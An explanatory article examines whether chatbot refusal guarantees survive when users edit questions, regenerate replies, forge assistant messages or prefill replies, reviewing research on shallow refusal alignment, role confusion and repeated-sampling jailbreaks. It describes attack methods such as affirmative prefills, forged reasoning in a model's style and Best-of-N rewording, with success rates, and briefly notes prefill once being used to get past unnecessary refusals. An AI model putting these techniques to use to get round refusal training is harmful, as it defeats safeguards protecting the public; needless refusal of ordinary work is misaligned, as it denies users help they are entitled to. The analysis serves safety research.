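# Safety guarantees when users can rewrite a chatbot's conversation history

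## How a chat history reaches the model and who can change it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model with an interface around it. The model takes in text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the message.

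Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as help making a weapon, and then test how often they refuse. Both the training and the tests use conversations. Somebody has to keep the record of a conversation and pass it to the model, and in many products the user keeps that record or can change it. A user may reword an earlier question, ask for a second reply, or add text that is labelled as the model's but that the model never produced. Whether a guarantee about the model's behaviour still holds after such changes depends on which changes the product allows and on exactly what was guaranteed.

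### From a list of messages to a string of tokens

The conversation history consists of the earlier messages that a model reads before writing its next reply. Each message has a role that labels its author: user, assistant (the model itself), system (instructions from whoever runs the product) or tool (results from a search engine or another program). Programmers handle the history as a list, but a model cannot take a list as input. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a software library that runs downloadable models, every chat model just continues "a sequence of tokens", however it was trained.

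A chat template converts the chat history into the model's input by writing out the messages in order and adding special tokens that mark who is speaking or where a message stops. Templates can differ even between models built on the same base model. Hugging Face compares two chat models based on Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template encloses each user message in a pair of markers, and the assistant's text follows directly. Zephyr-7B's template puts a marker naming the speaker before every message. Either model would perform far worse with the other's markers, because its chat training used only one format.

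The template usually ends the string with the marker that opens an assistant message. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The string does not record whether a person, another program or the model itself wrote the text after an assistant marker.

The string the model receives is its only source of information about a particular conversation. The model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed during a conversation and are the same for every user. A product that uses someone's preferences from last week must therefore put them into the string too.

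### A knock-knock joke over a stateless interface

Programmers use commercial models through an interface that takes a request and returns a reply. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", which means that nothing carries over to the next request automatically. The client, which is the program on the developer's or user's side, therefore sends the whole history with every request.

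The guide's first example is a knock-knock joke. The client sends one request containing three messages: a user message reading "knock knock.", an assistant message reading "Who's there?" and a user message reading "Orange." The service turns these into one string, with an opening for a fourth message at the end, and returns the obvious continuation, "Orange who?" To reach the punchline, the client must send five messages: the same three, the reply it received, and the user's next line.

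The developer, not a model, wrote "Who's there?" and included it in the first request of this conversation. OpenAI openly presents this as a way to construct a past conversation by hand. Its API reference, OpenAI's *Compact a response*, gives system and developer instructions precedence over the user's, and describes assistant messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model". "Presumed" is accurate because the simplest message format in that reference has fields for the content, the role, the type of item and a phase (interim commentary or final answer), but none for where the text came from. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states more directly that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and that developers can write their own.

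Convenience is much of the reason for leaving the history with the client. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* attributes the design to scalability, and lists ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot as exceptions that keep the history on their own servers. OpenAI also lets developers store conversations on its servers. The model must still process the whole history, and when a developer chains stored responses together, OpenAI bills every earlier token in the chain as input again.

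### The four changes

When a user edits one of their earlier messages, the new version replaces the old one and the model answers again from that point. Chat apps set aside everything below the edited message, so the conversation splits into branches, and the model reads only one of them. According to the advice site Artificial Ideas, Claude's app saves both versions but works only from the branch the user is currently on.

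When a user regenerates a reply, the model writes another one from the same history. The new reply usually differs from the old one because the software picks tokens partly at random, and the user keeps whichever is better. After a regeneration or an edit in a chat app, every assistant message in the history is still one the model wrote in response to the messages above it, even if the user chose it from several.

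That stops being true once a user inserts or alters an assistant message. This creates a forged assistant message, which is text labelled as the model's own earlier reply that the model did not write in that conversation. The term covers the harmless "Who's there?" as well as hostile text. A client that controls the whole list can also falsify the record without forging an assistant message, by deleting a reply or by changing a question and keeping the old answer. For example, if the model wrote "Yes, that's fine" about reheating rice, the client can place that reply under a different question.

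With prefill, the user supplies the first words of the model's current reply, and the model has to continue from them. In the token string, this looks almost the same as a forged earlier message, except that the template omits the marker that would close the final assistant message, so the next token belongs to the same reply. In Anthropic's example, a developer asks a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant", supplies the opening "The answer is (", caps the output at one token, and gets back "C". The service returns only the continuation, so anyone who wants to judge the full reply has to join the user's opening to the model's text.

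### What current products allow

ChatGPT users can edit any of their own messages, retry any reply, or branch a new chat from any reply, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page for one of the 2026 models. These controls do not let users rewrite the reply itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, the index of the help centre, lists "writing blocks" in which users edit drafts. These may be a small exception, because if an edited draft goes back to the model as the model's own text, the user has altered an assistant message.

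The controls also change over time. In the forum thread *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT*, users complained that an update had limited editing to the last message. In August 2026, others reported in *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour* that they could no longer return to the earlier branch after an edit. The first change limits how a user can alter the history, but the second affects only what the user can revisit, since the model was already reading a single branch.

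Users of Character.AI, a role-play app where people talk with invented characters, can edit the bot's messages, as Tech Issues Today's *Why Character AI's edit button goes missing sometimes* describes. At least some role-play apps give the model the edited message as the conversation continues, which technically makes it a forged assistant message. Users can create one with a button, without knowing what an API is.

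Developer interfaces accept assistant messages earlier in the history that the model didn't write. Whether they also accept prefill, a partial reply for the model to continue, now depends on the model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says support ended with the Claude 4.6 models, which return an error if the last message is a partial assistant reply but still accept assistant messages elsewhere. There are also some checks on edited histories. Claude Fable 5.1 can reject its own earlier reasoning if a client sends it back after changing what came before, although OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, says its own traffic is exempt.

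With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, the user runs both the model and the template. Hugging Face's library has a setting that removes the closing marker from the last message, and its standard text-generation tool treats a final assistant message as a prefill by default. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, users can prefill the reasoning with the same setting. They can also skip the template and type the tokens directly.

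| Change | Ordinary chat apps | Apps with editable bot lines | Developer interfaces | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one's own turn | Yes, though some apps limit it to the last message | Usually, by editing or rewinding | Yes | Yes |
| Regenerate a reply | Yes | Yes | Yes, by sending the same history again | Yes |
| Insert or alter an earlier assistant turn | No general control for it | Altering yes; inserting varies | Yes | Yes |
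| Prefill the current reply | No general control for it | Varies by app | Depends on the model: Claude 4.5 and earlier accept it, later Claude models do not | Yes, including the reasoning |

### Why people change a history for good reasons

Most editing has nothing to do with safety. People mistype a question, or see from the answer that they asked the wrong one. Editing the original message removes the mistake from the model's input, while a follow-up correction leaves it there. One participant in the ChatGPT thread about restoring edits used them to "explore different concepts, ask tangential questions, and manage context". Others were writing fiction and went back to change a detail before continuing the story. Several threatened to cancel or move to a competitor when the feature was cut back. Annoyed users are more likely to post in such a thread, but it does suggest that a company risks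 losing customers if it takes these controls away.

Handwritten assistant messages are useful as examples. A developer who wants answers in a particular style can start the history with two or three invented questions and model answers, and the model will tend to continue the pattern. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer a model's format, tone and structure, but it recommends wrapping them in labelled tags inside the prompt, which doesn't require handwritten assistant messages. So a service that refused such messages would inconvenience developers, but they could still give the model examples.

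Developers used prefill to control formatting. Starting a reply with an opening brace leads the model to write JSON, a data format that other programs can parse, without the polite introduction that would break the parser. An older guide, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, also recommended prefill for role-play, because putting a character's name at the start of each reply helped the model stay in character through a long conversation. Anthropic's later advice on migrating away from prefill covers two further uses, resuming a reply that broke off and getting past unnecessary refusals. The second makes it hard to separate good uses from bad by their form, since a developer whose harmless medical question was refused would prefill the reply in the same way as a user who wants something dangerous. Anthropic now considers this workaround unnecessary because its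 newer models refuse more appropriately.

A model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output together, and a long conversation eventually fills it. Services therefore offer compaction, which replaces old messages with something shorter. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, documentation for a tool that connects programs to many companies' models, gives an example in which a single block summarises an earlier discussion about building a web scraper, and the user's next question follows directly. Nobody in that conversation sent the summary as a message, so a rule that a history must match what was said word for word would prohibit this routine step unless it made an exception for summaries the service wrote.

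### What a guarantee would have to say

Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests. Developers supply harmful requests with refusals as the desired replies, or reward the model when it refuses, which adjusts its parameters until refusals to such requests become likely. This changes the probabilities of different replies without adding a separate rule for a program to look up. Companies often add other safeguards. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* distinguishes "protections trained into the model" from real-time checks and monitoring that run alongside.

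A safety guarantee can take an exact form. Let H be a set of histories, h any one of them, and ε (epsilon) a small number such as one in a million. The model is safe to level ε over H if

P(harmful reply | h) ≤ ε for every h in H.

The left-hand side is the probability that the model, given history h, produces a reply that an agreed judge would call harmful. The guarantee must hold for every history in H, so a single history that leads to a harmful reply half the time breaks it, however rare that history is.

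Developers more often measure an average, the share of typical conversations that end in a harmful reply. Suppose that out of a million equally common histories, one always leads to harm and the rest never do. The average is one in a million, but the smallest ε that holds for every history is 1, which guarantees nothing. Testing more typical conversations would still not measure the worst case. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations produce no harmful reply, we can say with 95% confidence that the average rate is below about 0.1%. But the sample almost certainly missed the one bad history, and a user who knows about it can choose it deliberately.

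Letting users write assistant turns makes H larger. Suppose a history has the shape of the knock-knock joke, with an assistant message between two user messages, and there are N possible messages. If the model always gives the same reply to the same input, the first user message determines the assistant's message, so there are N² possible histories. If the user writes the assistant's message too, there are N³. For messages of just ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 10^150 histories instead of 10^100. The larger set still contains every genuine history, so its worst case is at least as bad and may be much worse. A guarantee that covers only genuine histories therefore does not extend to the larger set.

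Real systems pick tokens partly at random, so almost any assistant message has some minute chance of occurring naturally, and the line between genuine and forged histories becomes a matter of probability. Write u₁ and u₂ for the user's messages and a for the assistant message between them. In an honest conversation, the chance that the model writes a and then gives a harmful reply is

P(a | u₁) × P(harmful reply | u₁, a, u₂).

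Suppose the model would give a particular reply to a user's first message once in ten million attempts, and that after this reply and the user's second message, it would write something harmful half the time. A user who sends the two messages without editing the history would see this sequence once in twenty million conversations. A user who inserts the first reply into the history would get the harmful one half the time, because the unlikely first reply is already there.

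Prefill also enlarges H, by adding histories that stop partway through a reply. Regeneration adds no new kind of history, but it lets the user request many replies, while ε limits the risk of only a single reply. H therefore depends on the product as much as on the model. In an ordinary chat app, H contains the histories that users can reach by writing their own messages and choosing among replies. Through a developer interface, it contains almost any list of labelled messages that fits in the context window. For an open-weight model, it contains every string of tokens that fits, whether or not the string follows the template.

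## Why refusal training depends on the earlier turns being real

A model processes genuine and forged histories with the same calculation, which draws each new token according to the text so far:

y_t ~ P(y_t | x, y_<t).

Here x is the conversation up to the start of the current reply, y_t is the reply's t-th token, and y_<t is the part of the reply before it. In ordinary use, the model sampled both y_<t and every assistant message in x. The formula has no term for where a token came from, so it works the same way when a user supplies some of the tokens.

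The probability of a whole reply is the product P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) and so on. If a user supplies the first k tokens, those tokens are fixed, so the first k factors become 1. This removes any protection that came from making those factors small.

### Two models with the same test score

Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time, and never gives harmful help after a refusal. It opens with agreement the other 1% of the time, and 90% of those replies go on to give harmful help. In ordinary use, the rate of harmful replies is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%. If the user supplies the agreement, the rate is 90%.

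A second model might open with agreement 9% of the time but answer harmfully in only 10% of those cases. It would also answer 0.9% of ordinary requests harmfully, so a test that counts those answers would give both models the same score. If a user supplies the agreeing opening, the second model would answer harmfully 10% of the time, a ninth as often as the first.

A careful tester could sort the replies by how they open. A thousand requests to the first model would yield about ten agreements, enough for a rough estimate. But if further training cuts agreement to one reply in a million, the tester will almost never see one, even though the 90% may not have changed. The 90% is also an average over the agreements the model itself tends to write, whereas a user can look for the wording that works best.

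Researchers disagree about why refusal training leaves the second figure high, and the disagreement matters because the explanations imply different repairs.

### Refusals that live in the first few tokens

The best-known explanation is that refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. The paper compares the safety-trained versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the base versions, which had learned only to predict text. On 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama model began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Making the base Llama model start with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that help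 with a request rarely follows such an apology, so safety training could get most of its effect just by making the apology likely.

To check whether training had taken this shortcut, they gave the trained and base models harmful answers and compared their predictions token by token. The predictions differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that. In the extreme case, training sets the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 and leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The whole answer then has probability 0, so the model passes any ordinary test, but a user who supplies the first token gets the rest. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the related argument that safety training suppresses harmful output without removing the ability to produce it.

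Qi and colleagues blame the way developers gather training data. People who write example replies don't write half a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores replies the model produces, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely goes on to produce harmful tokens that training could penalise.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why training may barely change the later tokens of a refusal, even though all of them are in the training data. Training changes a model where its predictions are poor, and the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well once it is under way. They prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions there (how strongly they respond to a change in the parameters) is below C√(2ε), where C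 is a constant. For ε = 0.0001 the bound is about 0.014C, so training hardly changes the predictions for later tokens. In real replies, though, they treat probabilities of around 0.5 as high, and at ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which rules nothing out. The theorem describes an idealised model, and the evidence for real models comes from the measurements.

Later work suggests that shallowness depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as a standard method, and the difference persisted 20 to 100 tokens into the reply. In an experiment in *ShallowDefend* (2026), researchers replaced a model's deliberation with text that ended in a fixed decision to refuse or comply, then let the model write the reply. A forced refusal made even models without safety training safe,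 as the shallow account predicts. But after a forced decision to comply, safety-trained models were still far safer than untrained ones, so the training had changed the body of the reply as well as the opening decision.

### Training that takes the record for granted

A different explanation is that in refusal training, the harmful requests come in user messages, while the assistant messages are mostly acceptable. Models are therefore rarely trained on histories in which an assistant message already contains harmful content.

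Duan and Qian (2025), in *Trojan Horse Prompting*, called this asymmetric safety alignment. They put harmful instructions into a forged assistant message, added a harmless-looking user message after it, and sent the history to one of Google's Gemini image models. They published a few of the resulting pictures. They also claim a significantly higher success rate than attacks through the user's message, but they report no rates for either, and the ablation studies they announce are missing. Their discussion section contains only the words "Work in progress". The pictures show that such an attack can succeed on that model, but they don't show why.

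Their hypothesis also describes the missing skill as correcting harmful assistant text that is absent from the actual history, which is a problem because a model has access only to the string it receives. If a forged message matches a genuine one token for token, training cannot make the model respond differently to the two. Training could make a model less willing to continue from harmful or out-of-character assistant text, whoever wrote it. The plausible part of the hypothesis is that models have had too little of this training.

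A model may have some resistance even in situations it never practiced, because training on one role affects the others. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) examined what chat models predict a user will write next and found that the assistant's preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones also appeared in these predictions. The preference was small or near zero in base models and grew with model size, and fine-tuning that never touched user messages could shift it. Refusal training may likewise affect how a model continues from forged assistant messages even if the training contained none, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

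### The same words on either side of the marker

A third explanation is where text appears relative to the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this position in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*. For each harmful request, a separate model wrote a short passage imitating the start of compliant reasoning. The researchers put the passage either at the end of the user's message or just after the assistant marker, and tested both versions on 32 open-weight models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, using five collections of harmful requests.

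Placing the passage at the end of the user's message raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points when models answered directly and by 2.8 points when they reasoned first. Placing the same passage after the marker raised it by 41.4 and 34.6 points, respectively, so the difference must come from the passage's position relative to the marker.

Li and colleagues attribute this partly to training, which scores the model only on assistant tokens. The model learns to respond to text before the assistant marker and to continue text after it. Models have had plenty of safety training in responding to text, but very little in continuing it.

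They also give a short proof based on attention, the operation by which a model combines information from earlier tokens. Its output is a weighted sum, which they write as

α_U V_U + α_S V_S + α_A V_A,

where V_U, V_S and V_A stand for the information held at the user's text, the marker and the attack passage, and the α terms are the weights. They assume that the most recent tokens get nearly all the weight. If the marker comes last, the output is then roughly V_S; if the attack passage comes last, it is roughly V_A, which they take to be more harmful. This assumes most of what it sets out to prove. It also treats the marker as unaffected by the text before it, when after the first layer of the network V_S already contains information from that text.

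Better evidence comes from *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025), which gave models the opening of a harmful answer and then inserted a fresh assistant marker partway through the reply. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening, but over 95% of the time with the inserted marker, even after a 500-token opening. The harmful text was still in the input, so the model could still detect it. In open-weight models, a simple classifier using the internal activations at the inserted marker distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. Classifiers using the activations at the last ordinary token did consistently worse. Refusal training has mostly taught models to refuse right after this marker, and inserting another one seems to trigger the same response.

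The position effect varies between commercial models. When Li and colleagues supplied the opening of the model's reply, the success rate of attacks on one set of requests rose from 1.9% to 3.5% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 1.5% to 75.8% against Gemini 3 Pro. These openings were short lead-ins, whereas Zhang and colleagues supplied up to thousands of tokens of actual harmful answers, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 would withstand those longer passages.

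### Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning

The explanations so far assume that role labels determine who the model thinks is speaking. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that they often don't, because models also infer the speaker from the style of the text.

The researchers put identical passages of web text under each of five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on those activations. When they applied it to a correctly labelled conversation about gardening, it gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with no labels and again 85% when they relabelled the entire conversation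 as user text. In a wider test on four open-weight models, text written by users still registered as user text, at 76% to 88%, after the researchers labelled it as tool output.

Their attack relies on the same confusion. They added forged reasoning to an ordinary user message, imitating the target model's style and giving a justification for complying with the harmful request. They tested this on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Without the forged reasoning, success rates were between 0% and 4%. With it, they exceeded 80% on o4-mini and the two open-weight gpt-oss models, and ranged from 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 models. Nonsensical justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones, at 60% against 63%. But when another model reworded the forgeries to remove the characteristic style and keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%.

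The restyling result is the strongest part of the case because restyling changes the style but leaves the argument in place. The researchers also sorted 626 attempts by how strongly the forged text registered as reasoning. The success rate was 9% in the lowest group and 90% in the highest, but the attempts mix original and restyled forgeries, so this partly repeats the same finding. A separate test avoids that overlap. An AI agent read web pages containing a fixed malicious command, and the researchers varied only the surrounding text. The success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the command registered more strongly as user text. The classifiers cover only four models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, so there is no such internal evidence for the GPT-5 models.

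A forgery doesn't have to carry the assistant's label. Users of an ordinary chat app can't alter the model's messages, but they can still imitate its reasoning in their own.

### What happens inside small models

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) examined the internals of four open-weight models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, while a prefill was working. The prefill was a short affirmative opening to the model's reply. With it, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from refusing all 100 harmful requests to refusing 3.

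Kwon trained a classifier on the model's activations at the end of the user's message to score how harmful the request was. Harmful requests that the model answered scored 0.975 on average, about the same as those it refused (0.966) and far above harmless requests (0.055). This is partly expected, because models process text from left to right, so a prefill can't change what the model computed before reaching it. But the scores do rule out the explanation that the model complied because its activations didn't represent the request as harmful.

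To locate the failure, Kwon next added back the pattern of activation that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones while the model was replying. Kwon counted the prefill and the next 18 tokens as the reply, so the first half ended about seven tokens after the prefill. Adding the pattern over the first half brought refusals back to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it over the second half brought back only 6%, even at double strength. This agrees with Qi and colleagues that the opening matters most, although restoring the pattern at a single token recovered only 9%.

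Kwon then blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the prefill, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. As a control, blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the input gave a refusal rate of 1%. In the base version of the model, which had no safety training, the same block cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In a 7-billion-parameter base model, the block cut it from 68% to 30%. So the prefill seems to work mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently. Safety training has a smaller additional effect. When the block took probability away from compliance, the trained model shifted about eight times as much of it to refusal as the base model did.

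These models are small, and the effects are partial, since a rise to 24% leaves most of the lost refusals unexplained. Kwon ran the full set of experiments on only two models, and the return of refusals did not replicate cleanly on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The prefill also worked less well on that model, leaving 24% of refusals in place, and a 14-billion-parameter model still refused 15% of the time. Nobody has run the same experiments on the largest models.

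Kwon also found that switching off any single attention head, one of the small parallel units that carry out attention, left refusals intact. This seems at odds with studies reviewed in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which traced safety behaviour to about 50 heads in Llama models, to 5% of neurons, and in one case to a single neuron. The results may be compatible, because Kwon did not test neurons and removing one head at a time could easily miss a group of 50. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that finding the components behind some refusals doesn't show that a model's safety as a whole is an added filter.

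### Where the explanations disagree

All of these accounts are compatible with the arithmetic of the invented example. They differ on what would bring the refusals back.

| Explanation | What should restore refusals | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow refusals | Training that reaches later tokens | Whose label the harmful text carries |
| Unpractised doubt about the record | Moving the harmful text to a user message | A fresh assistant marker after the text |
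| Position | A fresh assistant marker after the text | Whether the model wrote the text |
| Role confusion | Rewriting the text in another style | Changing the label |

Lyu and colleagues tested whether depth is the only factor. They let a refusal run to a random point, inserted a short harmful passage and had the model continue. Two safety-trained models continued harmfully more than 75% of the time, even though a genuine refusal came just before the passage. Extra training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals cut the success rate of 25-token harmful openings from 75% to 4%, but cut that of passages inserted mid-refusal only from 77% to 18%. Depth therefore matters, but learning to recover from a harmful opening only partly teaches a model to recover from harmful text later in a reply.

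The base-model result counts against asymmetric alignment as an explanation of prefill. A base model has had no safety training from which to learn to trust assistant text, yet prefills influence it in the same way. Forged earlier messages differ from prefills because the template closes them, adds the user's next message and opens a new reply with a fresh marker. If position explains the effect of prefills, the new marker should restore much of the model's caution, and forged earlier messages should be considerably weaker than prefills. If the cause is instead that models have had too little training in doubting the conversation history, forged messages should remain effective. Zhang and colleagues' results with inserted markers support the position explanation, but they inserted the markers into a reply in progress, with no new user message.

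The results on position and role confusion appear to conflict. Li and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, when it answered directly, stayed almost perfectly safe on three sets of requests despite reasoning-like text at the end of the user's message. Ye and colleagues jailbroke the same model more than 80% of the time with forged reasoning in the same place. The most likely reason is style, since Li and colleagues used the same generic passages for every target model, while Ye and colleagues imitated each model's own reasoning and added a justification. If so, text before the marker had little effect in the first study partly because it was a poor imitation, and that position is less safe than the study suggests. The two groups also used different requests and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

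A direct test would compare the same harmful text in a user message, a finished assistant message and the opening of the current reply, each in two styles, against a baseline without the forged content. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a suitable method, developed for ordinary tasks. It replays the user's messages, replaces every earlier assistant reply with the single word "Acknowledged", and has the model write the final answer again. Because this also shortens the history, the design includes a separate control for length. Applying this method to harmful requests would separate the effect of the forged assistant text from that of the user's own messages, which may explain part of the result.

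## Regenerating replies and re-asking until the model complies

A user can steer a conversation without forging any of it, by regenerating replies and editing earlier questions until the history contains no refusals.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each reply to a certain harmful request has probability p of being harmful. Regeneration gives the model the same history every time, without the discarded replies, so the tries are independent. All k of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one harmful reply is therefore

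1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 2%, ten tries succeed 18% of the time and a hundred tries succeed 87% of the time.

Benchmarks usually report an average over many requests, but the same average can correspond to very different risks from repeated tries. If each try has a 40% chance of success on 5% of requests and no chance on the rest, a single try succeeds 2% of the time on average. Ten tries succeed on only about 5% of requests, and further tries add almost nothing.

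| Tries per request | Success if every request has p = 2% | Success if 5% of requests have p = 40% and the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 18% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 87% | 5.0% |

Real defences can show the same pattern. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 100 disguised harmful requests to the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B, 100 times each. One defence, SAGE, instructs the model to assess a request before answering it, and it stopped 99.8% of the tries. A separate classifier stopped 95.6%. SAGE failed about a twentieth as often per try, yet 12 requests got past it at least once, compared with 10 for the classifier. If the classifier's 4.4% failure rate had applied equally to every request, about 99 of the 100 would have got through at least once. But its failures all came from ten requests, which succeeded on 44% of tries on average.

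### Keeping the steps that worked

Branching lets a user retry each step of a conversation until the model complies. Suppose an attack needs the model to comply with three steps in a row, and it has a 30% chance of complying with each. A single pass succeeds 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. With up to five tries per step, or at most 15 replies, each step succeeds 83% of the time and all three succeed 58% of the time. Using 15 replies to run the whole conversation five times from the start would succeed only 13% of the time, so most of the gain comes from keeping the steps that worked.

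Regeneration is a slow way to reach some of the histories that a forger can write directly. If the model produces a useful reply with probability q, a user needs 1/q tries on average to get one. A user regenerating by hand can realistically get a one-in-a-hundred reply, but not a one-in-ten-million reply.

A worst-case guarantee still holds under this kind of selection, but the bound on total risk grows with the number of replies. If the risk is at most ε for every history in H, then the total risk over k replies is at most kε, whichever branches the user follows, because the model writes every reply from some history in H. A guarantee about average risk does not provide this bound.

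### Asking the same question again

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often refusals change when the request does not. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to each of four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, repeating each request 20 times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. A seed fixes the random choices in a run. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as refusing, partly complying or complying.

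The share of requests that received more than one label ranged from 18% for Gemma 3 12B to 28% for Qwen 3 8B. On average, 7.8% of requests changed label between seeds at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1. Temperature 0 removes random sampling, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change a reply.

Part of the instability comes from the judging. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests that changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies of two of the models and agreed with Claude on 89% of them. Counting only the replies on which both judges agreed cut the share for those two models from 26.8% to 17.5%. Qwen 2.5 also gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, and Claude labelled those replies inconsistently for 9 of the requests.

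Requests for copyrighted text account for much of the rest. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By that definition, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, as were 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how often these models respond inconsistently to the most dangerous requests.

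Larsen also estimates that it takes a median of two tries to get full compliance, but only for the 454 of 3,504 request-model pairings that produced it at least once. A median of two means that the model complied about half the time, so it barely resisted most of these requests. The other 87% of pairings produced no full compliance in 20 replies, which resembles the right-hand column of the table. Larsen recommends testing each request at least three times, which identifies the majority label about 95% of the time for one of the models. But a user who keeps regenerating needs only one harmful reply, and ruling that out takes far more tests.

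Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled each request more times, first drawing 100 replies per request at each temperature from one small model, Gemma 3N E4B. The model failed in 5.5% of replies at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1, so removing the deliberate randomness prevented only about a quarter of the failures.

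Broadwater then compared four models, including GPT-4o, on about 225 requests. With three replies per request, 82% of request-model pairs showed no failure, and a few requests caused most of the failures. With up to 100 replies, the ranking of the models changed, and models with similar benchmark scores differed in failure rate by up to a factor of two. These failures include incoherent replies as well as harmful ones. Broadwater also reports that the failure rate per reply rose with the number of samples before levelling off, and concludes that small tests underestimate it. If the replies are independent, as the study assumes, more samples raise the share of requests with at least one failure, but they make the per-reply estimate more precise without raising it on average.

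Very rare failures take even more tries to find. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 313 undisguised harmful questions 10,000 times each. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. With random sampling, it gave a harmful answer at least once to 74% of them. The figures for Olmo 3 7B were 0.3% and 18%.

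With so many tries, small errors by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would report at least one harmful answer to 63% of the questions even if the model never gave any. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges on 50 harmful requests to the older Llama 2 7B. With one try per request, none of three automated judges found a success. After 100 tries, a check for the absence of refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a language model with a scoring guide counted 50%. The researchers read the replies informally and counted about 42%. The refusal-phrase check had counted incoherent text as success, but even the lowest estimate is far above zero.

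### Changing the question slightly each time

A user who can edit a question can vary it as well as repeat it. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, automated this by randomly changing characters in 159 harmful requests. They checked by hand the replies that a classifier flagged as harmful. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the unaltered requests succeeded 0.6% of the time on one try. With 100 altered versions of each request, at least one version succeeded for 41% of requests, and with 10,000 versions, for 78%. Against GPT-4o, 10,000 versions succeeded on 89% of requests.

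Those models are old, but the experiments help explain why repeated attempts work. Over 500 tries on three models, varying the text succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as resending it unchanged, so most of the gain came from the variation. When the researchers resent a version that had worked once, it produced another harmful reply only 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The search mostly found lucky combinations of wording and sampling, and few wordings that worked reliably. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced success by 1 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, but the attack remained effective.

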